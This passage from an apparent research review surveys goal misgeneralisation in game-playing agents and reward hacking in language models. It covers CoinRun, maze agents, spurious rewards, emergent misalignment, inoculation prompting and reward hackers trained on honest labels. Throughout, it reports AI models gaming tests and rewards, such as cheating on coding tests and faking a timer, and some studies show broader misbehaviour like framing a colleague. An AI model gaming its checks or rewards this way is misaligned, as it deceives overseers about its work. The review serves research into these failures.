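The distinction fits awkwardly with his original definition, which was supposed to identify a reward optimiser by a choice it makes. A model that prints the expected answers makes at least half of that choice, because it gets reward without completing the task. The distinction also depends on what counts as part of the grader. One commenter mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run quickly and changed the timer to report zero seconds. Another thought the timer was best seen as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make even this specification gaming.

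Other replies disagreed about whether the difference matters. One commenter thought that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did optimise reward in a weak sense. In some kinds of coding work it seemed to be trying to "solve the task", though it had other motivations and this was perhaps not the main one. Its standard for solving the task was closer to the reward than to what the user intended, but the commenter doubted that it would have tampered with the reward signal itself. A second saw little practical difference between this and literal reward-seeking, except in the rare case where a model could overwrite the reward value in memory. A third disagreed, arguing that the remedies differ. If a policy pursued reward itself, it would be more important to make the grader hard to manipulate, and less important to worry that training had instilled some unrelated goal.

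Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and has published conditions under which he would consider himself wrong. He thinks engineers could easily create one on purpose. They could prompt a language model to complete tasks in order to maximise a numerical reward, then train it on its responses with that instruction removed from the prompt.

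## When have game-playing agents learned a goal other than their reward?

The maze with red doors in *Risks from Learned Optimization* was a thought experiment. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran real versions of it while working together at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on games in which reward always coincided with something else, then changed the games so that it no longer did. They presented the results as the first empirical demonstrations of agents learning a goal other than their reward. A revised version appeared in 2022 with Lauro Langosco as lead author, and later work usually cites that one.

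The revised version calls the problem *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. The term does not cover an agent that simply stops behaving competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, so they did not count this as goal misgeneralisation.

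Koch and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. They trained each agent with PPO, usually on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The network had no memory and received only the current screen as input, not its reward. This makes these agents a fair test of Turner's argument, unlike the recurrent network in Gwern's lever example.

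### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The experimenters then put the coin at random places that the agent could still reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and collected the coin only when it ran into it by chance.

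This agent optimised its reward only in the weakest of the three senses discussed earlier, in that it scored highly in training. It did not behave as if maximising reward in the new levels, where stopping for the coin would have earned it a reward of 10.

Small changes to the training levels made a large difference. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin at a random position in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At 2%, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often, according to a comment by a reader, adamShimi, on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an informal account of the same work. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. He guessed that a few random coins might be enough to teach an agent that running right was too simple, but not enough to make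 it good at anything else. Shah and colleagues found that agents learned to collect coins placed anywhere when training varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level. The original CoinRun experiment is therefore an extreme case, in which training gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

It is less clear whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. In the 2022 version of the paper, the agent missed the coin less often than a baseline that was blind to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper promoting their company's own method, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues retrained the agent and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, against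 55.50% for a simple program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. They thought the agent's small lead probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. The baselines differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the coin had at most a weak influence.

### Cheese in the corner

Next, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They suggested that in both games the network had learned the goal that was simpler in terms of actions, such as "move right". But adamShimi pointed out that finding the top right corner of a maze is much more complicated than moving right.

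The result is less clear-cut when the cheese moves around a little during training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed one of the group's agents that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the choice even when the number of steps was the same, as if the agent were drawn to cheese that looked close.

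Mini and colleagues also found that the network represents one of these goals internally. Halfway through, the network holds 128 grids with 32,768 numbers in total, and 11 of the grids tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single one of these numbers, the agent often headed for the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. So the agent steers towards something the network represents, the cheese rather than reward. But it also steers towards the corner, and the researchers conclude that it has several goals that depend on context. An implicit reward could account for all its behaviour only if it made the cheese worth more when the cheese looked closer to the agent.

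### Colour and shape

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it could not rely on the line's position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Koch and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that the original game shrank the image before passing it to the network, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many of the same agents chose the line when it was green.

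Computers store yellow as a high value in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow object by looking at either one. Agents that had learned to look at the green channel would follow a green line, while those that had learned to look at the red channel would not. Changing the random seed alone could change which channel an agent learned to use. Some of these agents may have had a goal closer to "go to whatever is bright in the green channel", which few people watching them would have thought of. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One trained agent is therefore weak evidence of what a training method generally produces.

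Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually mattering more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Training had never required an agent to choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores are a useful kind of implicit reward, although the training reward didn't determine most of them.

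Ninety-six of these agents trained on one object first and then on another. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even if that stage never rewarded them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned much less about the second object's new features. Byrnes had suggested, in reply to Christiano, that an agent might come to value something early in training and protect that value later. In these small networks, early preferences lasted without any sign that the agent was protecting them. Brown and Young relate the effect to earlier findings that a dominant feature can suppress the learning of others.

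### Keys, shields and a misleading partner

In the fourth game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and the agent gets reward only for opening chests. Every key was worth collecting in training, where there were twice as many chests as keys, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

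Koch and colleagues described the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. According to adamShimi, the goal could equally have been to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The goal may also have been to open chests, with the agent having learned that keys are always worth fetching, as they were in training. In that case, the agent had the right goal but misjudged what achieving it required.

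Shah and colleagues created a similar situation with shields. Their agent gets +1 for eating an apple and −1 for being caught by a monster, and a shield destroys one monster. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Unlike the training in CoinRun, this training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agents ate some apples and never earned anything for picking up a shield. But agents that overvalued shields still did well in training. Training on episodes of 100 steps was enough to correct the problem.

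An agent that can observe its reward will not necessarily use it to correct its behaviour. The agent that visited coloured spheres is the most relevant example for Gwern's objection, because it had a memory and received its past rewards as an input. It had to visit the spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, and it learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then introduced a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner too and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them all. Gwern's recurrent network learned to change levers because the levers often swapped during training. The sphere agent's partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to stop following it when the rewards turned negative.

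### Why the reward function was not to blame

In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Its failure was goal misgeneralisation rather than specification gaming, because it scored poorly on a correct reward instead of scoring well on a flawed one. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, not incorrect.

"Correct" here describes the rule in the training program, but another rule would have produced the same rewards on the training levels. Suppose one engineer rewards the agent for touching the coin, and another rewards it for reaching the place where the coin lies in those levels. If they use the same random seed, they end up with identical networks, as in the earlier example with response C. If the agent then runs past a coin in a new level, this is goal misgeneralisation under the first engineer's rule, but it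 is what the second engineer trained the agent to do.

When people provide the reward, it is harder to tell whether a model has learned a different goal. InstructGPT, for example, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and had seen few harmful ones, which would make this goal misgeneralisation. However, OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters preferred such answers, the model was doing what it was rewarded for.

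### What an observer of the training levels would infer

In the training levels of CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching that end therefore both explain the agent's behaviour perfectly. The network's training data leaves this ambiguity open, and an observer using inverse reinforcement learning could not resolve it with more recordings of the same kind of level.

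Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons an observer may be unable to tell which reward an agent is optimising. The coin and the right-hand end are a case of *experimental* unidentifiability, in which two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far. *Representational* unidentifiability is more harmless. If an observer multiplies all rewards by ten, or adds the same amount to every state, an optimal agent behaves the same in every possible environment, so it doesn't matter which version the observer picks. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to eliminate experimental unidentifiability.

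Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for CoinRun. Their algorithm used examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, along with images from 50 new levels with no reward information. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. An agent trained further on the chosen candidate got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

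However, Armstrong's algorithm looked for what the designers might have rewarded, and needed a person to say which candidate they meant, while an observer who moves the coin and watches the trained agent learns what the agent pursues. In CoinRun that would be the right-hand end, so better observation would lead the observer further from the training reward. Amin and Singh's result also assumes that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward wherever it is, which may not be true of the agent that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

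### The actor and the critic learned different things

A further experiment showed that "reach the right-hand end" was not quite the right description of what the CoinRun agent pursued. PPO trains a policy, called the actor, and a network that predicts the return, called the critic. In these agents, the two shared all but their final layers. Koch and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately.

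Koch and colleagues tested the critic by comparing its estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They tested the actor by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The designers had rewarded getting the coin, but the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Koch and colleagues called moving right a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

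It is therefore unclear what "the agent" wants, even in a system this small. The critic would have wrongly predicted what this agent does, although people sometimes treat the critic as the part that holds an agent's values because it assigns a number to every situation. The actor chooses actions without using the critic's number, and it has no equivalent number that we could read.

Examining the network only on familiar levels can also mislead. When earlier researchers examined a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, its critic appeared to value the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin elsewhere, this value had generally disappeared. Jacob Hilton, one of the earlier researchers, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But he noted that jbkjr and Langosco had tested the network on a slightly different version of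 the game from the one it had trained on, so more than the coin's position had changed.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that actors and critics generally need different information. When the two had separate networks, trained on Procgen games, the critic's network contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the actor's contained 20% less. Recognising a level can improve the critic's forecasts, but the actor does better in new levels if it ignores such details. Separate networks may therefore make it even easier for the two to learn different proxies than it was in CoinRun.

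"Move right" is also still a hypothesis about the agent's goal. The experimenters chose it because it predicts the agent's behaviour, and they did not claim that the network represents it as a goal. The agent had never seen the far side of the wall, and may have kept moving right there because it did so on almost every other screen. Their formal definition depends on whether behaviour fits an agent with a goal better than a device that follows fixed rules, and it was practical only in a much simpler grid-world.

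### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

These experiments give little idea of how often goal misgeneralisation happens, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers designed most of the games to produce it. In most real tasks, the reward and its proxies would favour different behaviour at least occasionally during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how often this must happen to prevent goal misgeneralisation. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy goal and still do badly on the true one.

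Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 level out of 100. A policy that always goes to the corner gets the highest possible return in the other 99 levels and loses at most 1 in the remaining level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training always stops a little short of the best policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may stop at this policy, which could lose almost all of its return in levels where the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which of the nearly optimal policies the network tends to learn.

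Agents learned a goal other than their reward in experiments with three small grid-worlds. In two of them, one with cheese that was usually in the corner and one a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation until the proxy goal and the reward differed in about 10% of levels. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, a difference in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent it. CoinRun, where 2% made a large difference, falls between these figures. The results also bear on Christiano's argument that small differences between reward and task should push a policy towards reward. In the first two grid-worlds, a difference that affected 5% of levels might have had too little effect to change what the agent pursued. The networks were small and started from random weights, so these thresholds probably don't carry over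 to other systems.

The second theorem concerns a different aim, *minimax expected regret*. The regret of a policy in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimise regret against this adversary. If a policy always goes to the corner, the adversary gives it levels with the cheese elsewhere, so its regret there is no longer averaged with its regret on 99 easy levels. Any policy within 0.01 of the best by this standard has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any later mix of levels.

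Current methods only approximate this. They store levels that seem to have high regret and train on those more often. In most cases, this raised the proportion of distinguishing levels well above their share in the original mix. When the cheese was usually in the corner and 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while ordinary training failed. The strongest combination also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three grid-worlds at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

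Engineers rarely know the best possible return and have to estimate it, for example from the highest score the agent has ever achieved in a level. In keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels because chests were scarce there. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could find them only if its edits could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, but they point out that in practice it may be wrong there.

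## Can the same reward produce language models with different aims?

In the policy-gradient update, the reward only sets the size and sign of each step. The direction, ∇ log π(y | x), depends on the model's current weights, the prompt x, and the whole response y, including any reasoning before the answer. The same reward function could therefore produce quite different language models if the starting models, the instructions, or the reasoning that accompanies the rewarded answers differ. Researchers have varied all three and often found that the reward function alone did not predict the result, though they agree less about why.

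### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO with several reward functions to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, it had solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
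| The answer the untrained model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

The third row is the strangest, because a model that had learned to give wrong answers should have done worse. But the rewarded answers were the ones the model gave most often, on problems where its usual answer was wrong. Learning to give its usual answer therefore earned as much reward in training as learning to give a wrong one, and on MATH-500 the usual answer is often right. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so that rewarding them strengthened reasoning that was mostly sound.

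Other model families did not improve in the same way. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only when correct answers earned the reward. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards. With random or wrong rewards, models from both families mostly stayed the same or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the habit of writing Python code in answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6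 points. A version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but was more accurate without it. The effect of strengthening existing habits therefore depends on which habits the model has.

It is less obvious why random rewards should strengthen any habit, since with GRPO's group average as the baseline, they push every kind of response down as often as up. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argued that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although single runs still rose or fell by chance.

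Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed this. They derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect was too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the policy more certain of its existing preferences, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They cited experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

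The strongest rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly ruined the model's ability. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format, which had initially lowered its score.

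Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, so this test does not rule out that useful habits contributed. But Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, agree with Wu's. Rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy on that competition by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion.

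Neither memorisation of MATH-500 nor a tendency to write code explains every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, although it almost never wrote code in either. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, regards the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues have revised their summary to say that random rewards can produce large gains in Qwen models without improving their ability. None of the explanations involves a model pursuing its reward, and when the reward is random there is nothing for the model to pursue.

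### The same behaviour under different instructions

A higher mathematics score reflects a change in skill or habit and is little evidence of a change in aims. Experiments on *emergent misalignment* provide better evidence. Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced the term after they trained models on examples of insecure code. The models began to produce malicious advice and statements that humans should be enslaved, although none of the training examples were about either.

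*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the procedure with open models and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The Anthropic researchers first told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented articles and blog posts that described the tricks. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, which these papers call reward hacking and Turner calls specification gaming. It also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding rewards, for instance by cooperating with malicious users.

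One of the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the instructions but not the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, engineers tell the model during training to do what they don't want it to learn, and leave this instruction out when they use the model. Two papers from October 2025 studied the method in supervised finetuning, which makes a fixed set of example responses more likely. Supervised finetuning has no reward, but each step is equivalent to a policy-gradient update that gives every example the same positive weight. Two training runs with the same responses but different instructions therefore, in effect, reward the same behaviour.

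Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all passed the visible test by cheating. With an ordinary training prompt, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompt asked for code that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems properly. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems properly than it had before training. Instructions on unrelated matters, such as not to write in a certain programming language, worked much less well.

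In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the instruction, this model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Training on examples that only expressed odd tastes in art and music had also produced some emergent misalignment, and the same instruction reduced that too.

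Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. This fits the earlier example with two responses, where a reward of 1 for A moved its logit by 0.5 when A had a probability of 50%, but would have moved it by only 0.05 if an instruction had already raised that probability to 95%. A large network has no single logit for "malicious", but the same principle applies. If the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

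To test the idea, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant with a certain name had a certain trait, such as writing in capitals. A prompt with only the name then worked as an inoculation, though it had not before the model learned the association. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally inoculated better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. Their main cheating experiment fits the idea less well, because the inoculation prompts worked even though none of them made the untrained Qwen-2-7B cheat. The prompts may have made cheating more likely without making it common enough to appear in samples, but the paper doesn't show this.

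The main rival explanation is that the model does learn the bad behaviour but ties it to the training prompt, so tests without that prompt make the model look better than it is. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven inoculation experiments and argues that researchers can misread the results unless they control for the change of prompt. Consistent with this, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the "malicious, evil assistant" experiment with eight random seeds and found that the inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under some other prompts, including a harmless one. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar. The change of prompt can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions changed the prompt just as much and had little effect.

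The method can also be fragile. When Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on examples where it agreed with users, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even if they stopped agreeing with it. Researchers disagree about whether inoculation prevents a bad disposition or hides it, but on either explanation the same responses led to different models because the instructions differed.

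### Models that learned to cheat and little else

Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated MacDiarmid's experiment with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. In most conditions the models learned to cheat, but misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. After training on invented documents and then on the coding tasks, one Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test where it could frame a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the rate of misbehaviour on the colleague test was 39%.

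Some of this misalignment had little to do with reward. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models more misaligned, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. A comparison model trained the same way but with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues then tried six instructions about cheating. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when told to, but the instructions' effect on other misbehaviour was less clear than in MacDiarmid and colleagues' results.

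In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found an even more limited effect. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks. The models found the exploits without being told about them or trained on documents describing them, and gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. They designed the tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them and the models would have to pay attention to each task, but both models eventually found an exploit that worked on every task in one large group.

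The cheating carried over unevenly to new tasks, including a chess test. The models cheated well when a new task resembled the training tasks or the scoring was obvious. Elsewhere they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, and had also become somewhat more reward-seeking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise reports that exploits learned in four artificial games transferred in "structured but limited ways".

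Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on tests for broader misalignment as they had before Yudelson and Ivanov trained them. Their misalignment rates were around 1% on Betley's questions and close to zero on MacDiarmid's six tests, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the reverse of inoculation, with instructions that called cheating a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. A model that learns to disobey an instruction it associates with being good might become worse in other ways. The instruction briefly lowered the reward, but the model then went back to cheating without ever mentioning it, and its misalignment scores hardly changed.

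These results can't show that the instructions or documents made the difference, because the three groups also used different models, tasks and algorithms. Yudelson and Ivanov considered several explanations:

- **The starting model.** Some models may be resistant to emergent misalignment. But both of theirs became misaligned when they finetuned them on insecure code, so any resistance would have to be specific to reinforcement learning.
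- **The range of exploits.** A model that learns one or two tricks may come to treat cheating as part of its character, while a model that needs many may learn them as separate skills. Golechha and colleagues had guessed the opposite, that a greater variety of exploits would produce more misalignment.
- **Knowledge of the exploits beforehand.** Documents or instructions about cheating may lead the model to see it as a single bad trait. MacDiarmid's effect also appeared with instructions alone, so the documents are not essential.
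- **Too little training.** A longer or better-tuned run might have had a broader effect.

People who replied to the post added others. One suggested that Claude has a more consistent character than other models, so a change in one context spreads further. Another asked whether the models would misbehave if the test prompts looked like the training prompts, as *Conditional misalignment* suggests they would. A third knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning. If so, the published results make it look more common than it is.

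There is better evidence that the starting model affects how far cheating itself spreads. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, gpt-oss models finetuned on exploits went on to cheat on other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar contrast, in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to cheat even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of about the same size did not. The review also notes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit can't learn to use it, for the same reason that the reward of 100 for response C almost never had any effect.

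### Cheating learned from honest answers

In the experiments on cheating so far, the grader rewarded cheating or the training examples contained it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model could learn to cheat from honest answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass them all was to treat the faulty case specially. Azarbal and colleagues then took three steps:

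1. They told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special treatment for wrong ones, and collected its responses. It cheated in 28% of them.
2. They drew ten responses per problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining cheating. This left 146 examples.
3. They finetuned the model on these examples without the instruction that encouraged cheating.

The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in place during training, the same honest examples made the model cheat less, as one would expect.

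The examples contained honest programs, but the instruction had often influenced the reasoning that came before them. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered working around the faulty test expectations, then decided to write the correct logic first. Training on these examples made the model more likely to reason this way under an ordinary prompt, and on new problems that reasoning more often ended in cheating.

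The procedure is roughly the reverse of inoculation, in which a prompt makes bad behaviour in the training examples less surprising. Removing the instruction made the talk of tests more surprising, so on Tan and colleagues' account training would have changed the model's general tendencies more.

The most obvious objection is that some of the examples were not really honest, but Azarbal checked many by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the automatic judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody needed to judge whether it had cheated. Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated text. This usually works best between copies of the same model. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's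 examples, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in in every case, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

The result also depended on how often a model cheated before training. GPT-4o cheated more after this training, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before it, cheated less. For those two models, the honest endings may have had more effect than the suspicious reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task, and they finetuned the models on filtered answers instead of using ordinary reinforcement learning. They say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

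### Reinforcing text and reinforcing thought

Turner regarded the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, and said this view had helped him suggest the experiment. Oliver Daniels, who commented on the post, replied that researchers had worried about policies earning reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Others saw a difference from the usual stories, in which the wrong reasons help the policy earn reward, because here the model picked up a habit of thinking about cheating that did nothing to produce the honest answers.

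Another commenter pointed out that the experiment tests a weaker claim than Turner's. The reasoning was written out as part of the response y, so training directly raised its probability along with that of the program that followed. Turner's original claim also covered computations inside the network that never appear as text. An update tends to make whatever change to the weights most easily raises the probability of the same tokens, and that change need not strengthen the process that first produced them. Turner withdrew the general form of the claim in 2022 for a similar reason.

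The evidence from inoculation is similarly limited, because it shows that training on the same text under different instructions leads to different behaviour, but not which internal processes changed. Several readers suggested training a model on Azarbal's honest programs with the reasoning removed. If the model still learned to cheat, something other than the written reasoning must have caused this. Most who made a prediction expected the effect to largely disappear, and Azarbal agreed the test would be valuable.

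## Do language models come to pursue reward itself?

Cheating on coding tests can earn a model reward, but the cheating alone doesn't show whether the model is pursuing that reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Before and after training, they tested it on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a program written to fool the tests could pass. The share of these problems on which it cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model may have learned to think about how its work would be scored, or to try a few tricks whenever a test fails.

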